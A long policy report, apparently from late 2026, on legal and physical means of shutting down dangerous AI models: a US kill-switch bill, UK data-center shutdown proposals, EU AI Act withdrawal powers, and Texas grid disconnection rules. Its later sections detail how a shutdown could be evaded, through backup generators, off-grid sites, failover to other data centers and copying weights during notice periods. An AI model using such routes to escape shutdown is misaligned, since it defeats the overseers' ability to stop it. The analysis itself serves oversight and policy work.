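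Foreign governments have a similar worry. On July 22, the day before the bill was introduced, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A law with "kill switch" in its name would make the diplomats' job harder, even if its conditions were stricter than an export letter's.

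### False alarms and dependent services

An honest secretary could also wrongly conclude that an incident has occurred. The bill sets no standard of proof for that decision, and early evidence in a cyberattack is often poor. The best protection is to start with small measures. Wrongly suspending one account for a day does little harm, so DHS can do it on weak evidence. Shutting down a model used by millions calls for much better evidence, unless many people could die during the delay. The proportionality requirement supports this approach, but it refers only to the incident, so the secretary would not have to weigh the harm that the shutdown might do.

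That harm could be large. A Washington Examiner opinion piece is titled *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points to power grids and financial systems, which are so interconnected that an abrupt stop in one place can spread. The June shutdown, the example in Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, was milder because customers could switch to older Claude models. A hospital or bank that had built its software around one model might need days to test a replacement.

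The bill offers some protection to people and services that depend on a model. When DHS writes its rules, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to an older model. The company must also tell users about an order, although they might hear only after their service has stopped. Requiring operators of critical services to keep a tested fallback would protect those services better, and would help just as much when a model fails for ordinary reasons. Without fallbacks, the secretary might hesitate to shut down a dangerous model because too much depends on it.

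### Rival bills and prospects

Feldgoise and colleagues list other recent proposals to require kill switches, including a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Kean. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom set up an expert panel in September to study the idea, two years after vetoing a state bill that would have required kill switches.

The main competitor for Congress's attention is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Congress could in principle pass both bills, but they became part of a dispute over state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new obligations in those areas, while Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that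 moved toward Lieu's position, but no bill text had been released a week later.

Lieu said on November 9 that Congress could pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the end of the year. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus nine days later, and in January he will join the leadership of a House that his party controls. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, it will lapse, and he and Moran will have to reintroduce it.

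## British and European powers over data centers and models

The American bill targets companies that sell AI models. Some members of Britain's Parliament want ministers to be able to switch off machines in a data center there, whoever developed the model running on them. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, can already tell a developer anywhere in the world to stop offering a model to Europeans, but the machines running it can stay on.

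### Alex Sobel's amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament (MP), proposed the British power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government had introduced the bill in November 2025 to update the security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, and to extend them to data centers. According to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), Sobel told the House of Commons on June 2 that there was "no big red button to shut down a data centre". The campaign group ControlAI worked with him on the amendment, and eleven other MPs from several parties signed it.

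The full text is in UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026). It would have allowed a secretary of state (a senior minister) to order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- A network or computer system covered by the bill has been compromised.
- An AI system that is available to many people in Britain, or to essential services, caused or contributed to this.
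- The compromise is reasonably likely to contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

A minister could have acted before anyone was hurt, but only after a break-in or failure had begun. The AI system did not have to be acting on its own, so the power would have covered an attack on hospitals by a criminal gang using a model.

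Sobel said that the power would also cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centers. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, made the same claim, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The amendment's text does not really support this claim, because a model in training has no users and so is not yet available to a substantial number of people. The research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face had no customers either, so the amendment might not have covered a similar attack launched from a British data center. A minister could have stopped a training run by closing the whole building, but only if another AI system already in use had caused an emergency.

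The amendment would also have left it to ministers to create the power through later regulations, and a government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to write them.

The text would have given operators a right to go to the High Court, but only against officials' enforcement measures. If a minister reasonably believed that an operator had broken the rules on shutdown equipment and drills, or was about to, regulations could have let officials close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. Officials would then have had to give the operator written notice and tell it about its right to go to court. The judge could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the measures, or ordered compensation. The text required notice only after officials had acted, although Computer Weekly describes operators getting as much notice as possible of a planned shutdown. The right to go to court did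 not mention the original shutdown order, but an operator could probably have contested that order through judicial review, the usual way to challenge a minister's decision in court.

Parliament would have received a report on any shutdown order within seven days. The data center could not have reopened until it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

### Shutdown drills as a legal duty

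The most useful part of the amendment may have been the preparation it required. Data centers that train or run AI systems would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide a secure channel for the minister's orders, and hold regular exercises to check that they could receive and carry out an order. Failing to do so would have been a crime. The AI Kill Switch Act would not require companies to practice a shutdown.

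Drills matter because many of the likely problems are ordinary. A night-shift engineer who receives an order may not know whether it is genuine or who is allowed to act on it. Many data centers rent space to customers who bring their own servers. The operator controls the electricity and cooling but may not know which machines run a particular model. To stop one AI system without shutting down the whole site, the operator would need an up-to-date list from its customers, and a drill would show whether that list was accurate. OpenAI missed a checkpoint in July even though it controlled the machines involved.

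Sobel's text left the frequency and difficulty of the drills to the regulations. Acknowledging a test message would show only that the channel worked. Switching off a whole hall of servers would be a much better test, but it could interrupt a bank or hospital whose software runs there. A sensible rule might require operators to stop a few machines within a time limit, without warning, several times a year, and to shut down a whole hall occasionally during planned maintenance.

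An attacker who broke into the secure channel could send a false shutdown order to many data centers at once, so the drills would also need to test whether staff reject forged orders.

Small sites might escape these duties. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the bill covers data centers with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company uses the site only for its own computing. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a one-megawatt site could hold roughly 800 chips and a ten-megawatt site roughly 8,000. The bill would therefore cover a frontier training run that needs 10,000 chips or more, but a company could run many copies of a finished model in a private data center below the ten-megawatt limit.

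### What became of the amendment

MPs debated the bill on June 16, four days after the US government's order took Claude Fable 5 offline. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), they voted on three other amendments but not on Sobel's, and then passed the bill without a recorded vote.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. He called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government resisted this too, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". That is true of AI as a whole, but Clement-Jones asked for a power over dangerous systems and the data centers running them. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud provider Civo, made a better objection. He welcomed the emergency powers but thought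 they solved only half the problem, because Britain relies heavily on foreign technology companies.

TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* records that in February a minister refused to single out AI in the bill's rules on reporting incidents because the bill was "technology-agnostic". On October 19, after the Hugging Face attack and several similar incidents, the government changed course and proposed an AI clause of its own. The clause is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

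Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models, make developers run tests, and penalize those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, focuses on a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He objects that reporting a near miss would be voluntary. When Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Neither Smith nor Miller describes a power to shut down a model.

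By late November the bill was back in the Commons, where MPs debated the Lords' version. It still needed royal assent, the last step before a bill becomes law. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a less authoritative source, the main duties will probably not take effect until around 2028, because ministers must first consult companies and write detailed regulations.

### What British ministers can do without it

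Britain has no ready-made shutdown system, as Sobel said, but ministers could use an existing broad emergency power to order one data center to close. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, under three conditions set out in section 21. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it. The need for them must also be urgent, for instance because existing laws would be too slow or too weak.

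Section 19 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to communications, transport, health services, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. An AI-driven attack on hospitals or the electricity grid could easily qualify. A training run that might produce a dangerous model in three months would be much harder to include, because the emergency must at least be about to occur.

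If the test is met, the regulations can impose a wide range of measures, including bans on particular activities and the confiscation of property. The monarch normally makes them by order, on ministers' advice. If waiting for that order would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them alone, so a shutdown could become law within hours.

The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even with approval, they end after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones if the conditions still hold. They must be proportionate, and any offence they create can carry at most three months in prison.

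The British government has little experience to show how Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 would work in an AI emergency. It did not use Part 2 during the coronavirus pandemic, relying instead on public health law and a new act of Parliament. Part 2 also doesn't require data centers to install shutdown equipment or practice using it, so a minister could order a shutdown and then learn that the operator had no safe way to carry it out within hours.

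Once in force, clause 43 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also let a minister direct a regulated company to take or avoid particular steps when an actual or threatened compromise of its systems endangers national security. The direction would have to be necessary for national security and proportionate. It would not need Parliament's approval or be subject to the 30-day limit on emergency regulations.

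A minister could try to use clause 43 to make an operator disconnect or switch off machines. Its test, a threat to national security, would be easier to meet than Sobel's, because such a threat can fall well short of a catastrophe. If a court accepted this use of the clause, the bill would mainly lack the shutdown equipment and the drills. But the clause was written for cybersecurity, and an operator could argue that closing an entire data center goes beyond what Parliament intended, a question Sobel's amendment would have settled.

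It is less clear who would check how ministers use clause 43, because they could keep a direction secret for security reasons. In February a minister told the committee examining the bill that some part of Parliament would be able to scrutinize even redacted directions. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records that Ben Spencer, a Conservative, returned to that answer in a point of order two weeks later, after receiving a letter on the subject.

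### How the European Commission can withdraw a model

The European Union's power comes from the AI Act and covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission enforces the Act's rules for these models through its AI Office and has had full enforcement powers, including fines, since August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

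The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. A panel of independent experts can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the Commission may then investigate.

The Commission would normally begin with Article 91, which lets it set a deadline for the developer to provide technical documents and any other information needed to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, but only after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can then require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it.

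Under Article 93, the Commission can act on the results by asking the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A restriction could limit who may use the model or how. Withdrawal means the developer stops supplying the model in the Union. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as getting the system back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer could recall a model that runs only on its own servers, but probably not one that customers have downloaded.

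Article 93 is written in terms of requests, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that refuses one. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if the developer withholds information or refuses access to the model.

The AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of annual revenue, or about eleven days' income. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue would owe at most $1.2 billion, as much as 60 days of the highest fines under the AI Kill Switch Act. If a fifth of that revenue came from Europe, the company could still earn $8 billion there in a year while refusing to comply. The AI Act has no daily penalty that accumulates until these developers comply, although the Commission could presumably open a new case.

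### How long a withdrawal would take

The AI Act sets no timetable for the whole sequence. The only fixed minimum is the ten working days that the Commission must normally give a developer to respond before it imposes a measure. This minimum comes from the EU's general rules on product safety, which Article 94 applies to AI developers. The other times in this table are rough estimates of how long a cooperative company might need to gather documents and testers might need to examine a large model.

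| Step | Legal basis | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| The developer supplies information | Article 91 | 2 to 4 weeks |
| The AI Office evaluates the model | Article 92 | 4 to 12 weeks |
| The developer responds to the proposed measure | Article 94 | At least 2 weeks |
| The Commission decides and the developer carries it out | Article 93 | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Total | | About 9 to 20 weeks |

A dispute over access to the model could add months. The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before most of these steps. In the last of these dialogues, the developer can offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case. This could produce a better result than a ban, but a reluctant company could also use it to delay.

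The AI Act has no dedicated emergency procedure for general-purpose models. But the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, lets the Commission order interim measures when users face an urgent risk of serious damage.

The Commission might still be able to act faster under the existing text. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk, but it does not clearly require one before the Commission can demand a withdrawal. The product safety rules also let an authority act first and hear the company afterwards when the matter is urgent for health, safety or certain other public interests. If the Commission relied on both points, it could in theory demand a withdrawal within days. The developer could then ask the EU's courts to suspend the decision, arguing that the Commission had skipped the investigation meant to justify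 it. The Commission would have a stronger case if it already had the developer's test results from an earlier request.

The Commission is not known to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any general-purpose model under Article 93. By early December 2026 it had held its enforcement powers for about four months, roughly as long as the slower sequence in the table would take. It can request information or begin a dialogue without announcing it, so it may have already taken these earlier steps.

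### A model running in the United States

Suppose a company trains and runs a model in Virginia and sells access to customers in London and Paris. The British government could not use a power over British data centers to switch it off. If the emergency test in the Civil Contingencies Act was met, ministers could order internet providers in Britain to block the service, or forbid hospitals and utilities to connect to it. Some people would get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

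The government's new AI clause could apply to the developer itself. Smith explains that if a British energy company or data center relied on the model, the model's developer might count as a "critical supplier" under the bill. Ministers could then demand information or tests, but the model would still be running in Virginia even if the developer complied fully. Britain would need help from the developer, its cloud provider or the US government to have the model switched off.

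The shutdown power would work better on an American model hosted in Britain. Onwurah told MPs that Amazon and Microsoft together hold 70% to 80% of Britain's public cloud market, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). An order would therefore often go to an American company with staff and machines in Britain, where the government could enforce it. But if the developer had another copy of the weights in Virginia, it could move its customers to that copy within hours. Sobel's conditions for reopening would have applied only to the data center the minister had closed.

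The European Union has more influence over the Virginia company because the AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Developers outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there. The company could obey a withdrawal order by closing European accounts and refusing connections from the EU. This is much easier than checking users' nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June. Developers have already delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States, according to research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that Smith cites.

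After the withdrawal, people elsewhere could still use the model, and any copies that Europeans had already downloaded would still work. The company could also keep using the model internally, as with the American export order in June. Withdrawal would therefore help against a chatbot that gives Europeans dangerous medical advice, but not against an attack on European hospitals from American servers, because an attacker doesn't need to be a customer in Europe.

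A withdrawal could even make such an attack harder to stop. Smith notes that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. In October, someone used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Losing such tools would hurt British and European security teams, as losing Mythos 5 hurt its users abroad in June. Attackers elsewhere could keep using the tools.

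## Cutting a data center's power

A British or European order would depend mostly on companies to carry it out, but an electricity utility can disconnect a data center without the cooperation of anyone inside. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires utilities to prepare for such disconnections before they connect the largest new users. Legislators wrote it to prevent blackouts, so it is a good test of whether powers meant to protect the grid could also stop a dangerous AI workload.

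Most of Texas has its own electricity grid, run by a nonprofit, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which the Public Utility Commission of Texas regulates. According to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, by August 2026 developers had asked to connect projects that would use more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. Roughly 90% of the projects were data centers. Many will never be built, but Texas is likely to host a large share of America's AI chips.

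### Who can disconnect a data center in Texas

A grid operator has to keep supply and demand constantly in balance. When electricity runs short, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, first pays generators to produce more and willing customers to use less. If that fails, it orders utilities to cut power to customers who never agreed to be interrupted, a step engineers call firm load shed. ERCOT last did this on a large scale during the winter storm of February 2021. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

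The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) adds two compulsory powers and a paid program for such emergencies.

| | Which sites | When | Notice | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off equipment | Sites connected to high-voltage transmission lines after December 31, 2025 | During firm load shed | No fixed period | The utility reduces or cuts the site's grid power |
| Backup order | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts (MW) with enough backup for at least half their demand | After ERCOT has used almost all its market tools | "Reasonable notice" | The site runs its own generators or uses less power |
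| Paid program | Volunteers with demand of at least 75 MW | Before an expected emergency | At least 24 hours | The site stays on reduced power until the emergency ends |

Under both compulsory powers, ERCOT gives the command to the local utility, which deals with the data center. The utility must coordinate with the customer where feasible, but it doesn't need the customer's consent. Certain critical industrial plants and natural gas facilities are exempt from the cut-off requirement, as are older data centers. A utility can still open the circuit breakers that feed an older site, but the law doesn't require it to have a plan for doing so safely.

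The 75 MW threshold would cover a very large training run. A run on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 125 MW before cooling, while a run on 10,000 needs only about 12.5 MW.

In July 2026 the commission set more precise terms for one site, a 260 MW AI data center beside a wind farm. It approved the site on the condition that it can cut its entire load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency. If necessary, a physical breaker must disconnect it. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". The developer, Crusoe, and the planned operator, Ensign, had argued that taking the whole site offline was disproportionate, but the commission rejected that argument. The breaker could disconnect roughly 200,000 chips, assuming each draws as much power as an H100.

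The general rules are newer and still incomplete. In July, Texas regulators announced that data centers must quickly reduce their consumption when ERCOT orders it (FOX 7 Austin, *New rules for data centers in Texas announced by regulators*). The Public Utility Commission adopted its wider connection standards on September 18, after dropping a non-refundable fee and extending some deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). It is taking comments until December 14 on a standard contract between utilities and large users.

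ERCOT is not known to have used either compulsory power against a data center. The requirement for cut-off equipment applies only to sites connected since the start of 2026, and ERCOT can use the equipment only when it is already disconnecting customers.

Texas acted faster against data centers that were not yet running. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to audit the projects waiting for a connection, and ERCOT stopped approving new connections of 75 MW or more the same day. As of November 28, the National Law Review had found no notice lifting the pause. A governor who feared a company's next model could perhaps delay its new data center this way, but the company could train the model at a site that already had power.

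### Federal emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the U.S. energy secretary order temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity. The secretary must first find that an emergency exists because of a shortage of electricity, a sudden rise in demand or "other causes", but can act without a hearing or advance notice.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright used this power on data centers during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. On January 22, he asked grid operators to be ready to use backup generators, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid* (2026). ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, applied for an order on January 24, and Wright issued it the same day. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) says ERCOT could direct data centers and other large users to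 run their backup generation, but only as a last resort and only if ERCOT was in the highest level of energy emergency or about to declare it. The order expired on January 27.

The Department of Energy issued two more emergency orders on January 26 (*Secretary Wright issues two emergency orders to stabilize the grid*, 2026). One covered PJM, which runs the grid in the Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, including Northern Virginia, where there are many data centers. The other covered Duke Energy in the Carolinas.

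Wright's orders could take data centers off the grid, but their purpose was to free electricity for other customers while the computers kept running on backup generators. The orders also let operators ignore limits on emissions and noise, which Senate Bill 6 does not do. Wittenberg's *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (2026) reports that nearby communities could have been exposed to dangerous diesel fumes. Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026) cites the department's estimate that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. The orders exempted generators that served a critical backup need, such as those at defense sites.

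Demand stayed below critical levels, and the grid operators in Texas and the PJM region did not ask data centers to switch to their generators, according to Bisnow's *US lets grids tap data centers for power*. The episode still shows that the federal government can issue an electricity order on the day a grid operator asks for it, much faster than the European Commission could withdraw a model.

### Can officials cut the power because of what a model computes?

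Suppose Texas officials learn, while electricity is plentiful, that a data center is training a model they consider dangerous. Neither compulsory power in Senate Bill 6 would apply, because ERCOT would not be shedding load or running out of market tools. The state's reliability rules (*16 Tex. Admin. Code § 25.52*) define an energy emergency as an event that causes or could cause firm load shed, so a training run doesn't qualify unless it threatens the electricity supply.

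A real power shortage might not solve the problem. *Load Shedding, Curtailments, and Redispatch* (2001), a rule of the Texas commission, requires ERCOT's emergency procedures to be "non-discriminatory". Officials can treat a hospital differently from a data center because hospitals are critical users under the state's rules. They would find it harder to justify a utility disconnecting one data center, but not an identical one next door, because of the AI model the first was running.

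Regulators have also defended their powers over data centers in a way that would make such an order harder to justify. In July 2026 the commission approved "ride-through" rules, which require data centers to stay connected through brief grid disturbances (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers*). An industry representative threatened to sue if the rules substantively affected her members, arguing that ERCOT lacked the expertise to set requirements for gas terminals or chip factories. R. Floyd Walker, a lawyer at the commission, replied in a memo that regulating a data center's infrastructure is different from regulating the data center. He compared the rules to home wiring rules, which affect homeowners but do not regulate them, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. If ERCOT disconnected a site because of its training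 run, the developer's lawyers could cite Walker's memo to argue that ERCOT was regulating the data center itself.

The case would be much stronger if the model were attacking the grid. An AI agent breaking into power plants' control systems could cause an energy emergency, and disconnecting the machines running it would protect the electricity supply. ERCOT would still need to know which building the agent was running in. The Hugging Face investigators took about nine days to find that out.

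A federal order would face similar difficulties. The phrase "other causes" in section 202(c) is broad enough to include a cyberattack, but the law lets the secretary order people to connect facilities and to generate or deliver electricity. It does not mention cutting off a customer. The government could argue that diverting a data center's electricity elsewhere is a decision about delivery. That argument would be plausible during a shortage but weak when nobody else needed the power.

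Section 215A of the same act is a better fit for an attack on the grid. Once the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order measures to protect critical electric infrastructure, and those orders can bind its users as well as its owners. A "malicious act" by electronic means can justify the declaration. A court might have to decide whether an AI agent can act maliciously when no person intended the attack. The section would not cover a model that helped someone design a biological weapon, because that doesn't endanger the grid.

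Federal regulators also leave much of the relationship between a utility and its customers to the states. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that six regional grid operators outside Texas have proposed new rules for large users, and that the terms for reducing a user's power differ by region. An official who wanted to disconnect data centers in several states would face several sets of rules.

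A Texas governor might do better to rely on the state's disaster law than on its electricity law. The disaster law covers an imminent threat of severe harm from any natural or man-made cause, and lets the governor commandeer private property if necessary. The disaster would still have to be at least imminent, which is hard to prove about a half-trained model. A legislature could also pass a law granting direct power over electricity. China used its control of electricity supply against a whole class of computing when it shut down cryptocurrency mining in 2021.

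### What keeps running after the breaker opens

A data center can keep computing after it loses its grid connection. Batteries take over immediately and keep the servers running until the diesel generators start. Some sites also get much of their ordinary power from their own gas turbines. The figures below are typical, but sites vary widely.

| Source | Time to take over | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
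| Batteries | Milliseconds | A few minutes, sometimes 15 or more |
| Diesel generators | 10 seconds to a minute | One to three days on stored fuel, longer with deliveries |
| On-site gas turbines | None if already running, otherwise minutes | As long as gas keeps arriving |

Backup power for every chip is expensive, and a training run can survive an interruption, so a developer may back up only its storage and network equipment. At such a site, the run would stop within minutes of a power cut. A site with full backup could continue the run for days. This would be legal under the backup order in Senate Bill 6, which lets the customer choose between running its generators and using less power.

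To stop a fully backed-up site, officials would also have to cut off the fuel for its generators. A diesel generator burns about 70 gallons an hour for each megawatt it produces, so a 125 MW training run would use nearly 9,000 gallons an hour, about one full tanker truck. Police could easily stop the trucks at the gate, but a company with 48 hours of fuel already on site could keep training for that long after the power cut.

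On-site gas turbines are harder to stop from outside than grid power. A gas company would have to close the supply, and neither ERCOT nor the electric utility can order it to. Otherwise, someone has to enter the site and shut the turbines down. Once inside, officials could switch off the servers instead, which would be more precise.

Some data centers may have no grid connection to cut. The American Public Power Association (2026) notes that fully isolated sites would generally fall outside the connection process run by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, although they might still have to register with the commission. Such a site could power a model's training entirely from its own gas supply.

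Texas's rules may push more developers in this direction. After the commission's July order, Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn that building a data center beside a power plant "now essentially requires full backup capacity". He later told Utility Dive that he meant enough to carry the site for a meaningful period, and called this an untested assumption. If he is right, rules that make data centers easier to disconnect from the grid will also make them better able to keep computing afterwards.

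### A training run that loses power

Take a training run on 100,000 GPUs that saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. The utility opens the breaker, and the chips have no backup. In the worst case, the power fails just before the next checkpoint and the developer loses half an hour of work:

$$100{,}000 \text{ GPUs} \times 0.5 \text{ hours} = 50{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

The power cut destroys about 50,000 GPU-hours of work, worth $150,000 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. A 60-day run on the same cluster uses 144 million GPU-hours, so the loss is about 0.035% of the run. If the batteries last five minutes and the software saves a checkpoint as soon as the grid fails, the developer may lose almost no work.

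Cutting the power stops the model from improving for as long as the outage lasts, but the developer keeps nearly all the progress it has made, because engineers can restart training from the last checkpoint when the electricity returns. The cut itself erases at most 50,000 GPU-hours of training, and each day without power prevents another 2.4 million.

The developer could also restart training elsewhere. Developers often keep checkpoints in more than one place, so they may need only a new set of chips. If the only copy is in the building that lost power, a small generator could run the storage servers and an internet connection. A full training checkpoint contains the weights and a record of how training has been adjusting them. If it takes up 10 terabytes, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it in about two hours and fifteen minutes. If the run had 30 days left, a cluster with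 a quarter as many chips would need about 120 days to finish it, assuming that training speed is proportional to the number of chips.

Advance notice would give an unwilling developer more time to copy a model's weights elsewhere. The notice in the Texas order protects equipment and customers in an ordinary grid emergency. With 60 minutes' notice and another 30 minutes to comply, the developer could send out nearly seven terabytes over the same connection, while a finished model's weights might occupy only one. Officials who feared this would need to cut the network connection before the power and skip the notice, which the order allows if giving it is not practicable.

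A power cut is even less reliable against a model already in use. A company that serves customers from several data centers can switch them to another when one fails, often within minutes. Every utility that powers a site with a copy of the model would have to disconnect that site. If the model had spread to unknown machines, the only option left would be wide-area blackouts, which could do more harm than the model.

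### How a sudden disconnection can harm the grid

Disconnecting a very large user can endanger the grid. Generators can't reduce their output instantly, so if a lot of demand disappears at once, the grid's voltage and frequency rise. If they rise too far, protective equipment disconnects power plants, which can leave the grid with too little electricity.

On July 10, 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips, and about 1,500 MW of data-center load moved to backup power almost at once. The data centers' own protective systems had disconnected them without an order from any grid operator, and many stayed on backup until staff reconnected them by hand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that the sudden loss of load had raised the grid's frequency and voltage, and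 that operators had to adjust equipment to bring the voltage back down. Nobody lost power, but NERC warned that grid operators had not planned for losing so much load at once, and that losses could grow as more data centers connected.

Texas RE's *Large Load Update* reports that NERC sent the industry a formal alert about large electricity users in September 2025, with responses due in January 2026. Texas's ride-through rules are meant to address the same danger, which is that data centers will disconnect themselves in response to a small disturbance. The state's Senate Bill 6 makes it easier for a utility to disconnect them deliberately.

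Cutting power to a single 125 MW training run would probably cause little trouble, since it would take twelve of them to match the load that Virginia lost. But if officials ordered every AI data center in a region to stop at the same moment, they might cause a blackout. They could avoid this by telling the grid operator first and disconnecting the sites in stages. To halt 1,500 MW, for example, the operator might remove 300 MW every ten minutes and finish in 40 minutes, adjusting power plants between steps. The sites would also have to be reconnected gradually.

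Stopping a job through software requires the same care as cutting the power. When a developer ends a job on 100,000 chips, the chips' electricity use falls within seconds, although the idle machines still draw some power. A government that ordered several developers to stop training immediately could therefore disturb the grid without cutting power to any data center.

### What else goes dark

Cutting a data center's power may also cut power to its neighbors, depending on how the site gets its electricity. A large site in Texas usually has its own connection to the transmission lines, so the utility can disconnect it without cutting off the homes around it. A smaller data center may share a local line with shops, houses or a clinic. If the utility has no switch for that building alone, it would have to black out the neighborhood or send someone to the site.

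The utility can't choose which workloads inside a data center lose power. Suppose the 125 MW training run shares a 300 MW campus with other tenants, including banks, retailers and a hospital group. Opening the main breaker would also cut the grid supply to the other 175 MW. If only the other tenants had backup generators, the cut would stop the training run and leave their servers running. But if only the developer had them, the training run could continue while the other tenants' servers shut down.

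The Texas rule that classes hospitals as critical users covers their electricity, but it may not protect the computers they depend on. A hospital could keep its lights and ventilators running but lose access to its patient records because they are on a server in the disconnected data center. Doctors can work from paper for a while, but they might miss an allergy or a recent test result. ERCOT might accept that risk for an hour during a grid shortage. But to keep a dangerous training run off for weeks, the state would need to give the hospital time to move its records first, or find a way to restore power to the other tenants but not to the developer.

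## China's shutdown of cryptocurrency mining in 2021

In 2021, Chinese officials told electricity companies to stop supplying Bitcoin mines. Within about a month, an industry that had provided nearly half of the world's Bitcoin computing had shut down, left the country or begun operating in secret. No other state is known to have stopped so much computing on its own territory. Officials in Texas, by contrast, can disconnect a data center to protect the grid, but not because of what its computers are doing.

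A Bitcoin mine is a building full of machines that guess numbers. The first machine to find a number that passes a mathematical test adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and earns new coins. Analysts measure mining by its hashrate, the number of guesses per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second. The main cost is electricity. Mining used about 1.1% of China's electricity in 2020, according to an estimate in Fortune (2021).

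### From a committee meeting to a power cut

Inner Mongolia, a northern region, acted before the central government. In February 2021 it promised to close all its cryptocurrency mines by the end of April to meet its energy goals, as Caixin Global (2021) reported. On May 21, Vice-Premier Liu He chaired a meeting of the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee. The official summary, gov.cn's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), has half a sentence on mining, in which participants called for efforts to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin". They announced no deadline or penalty.

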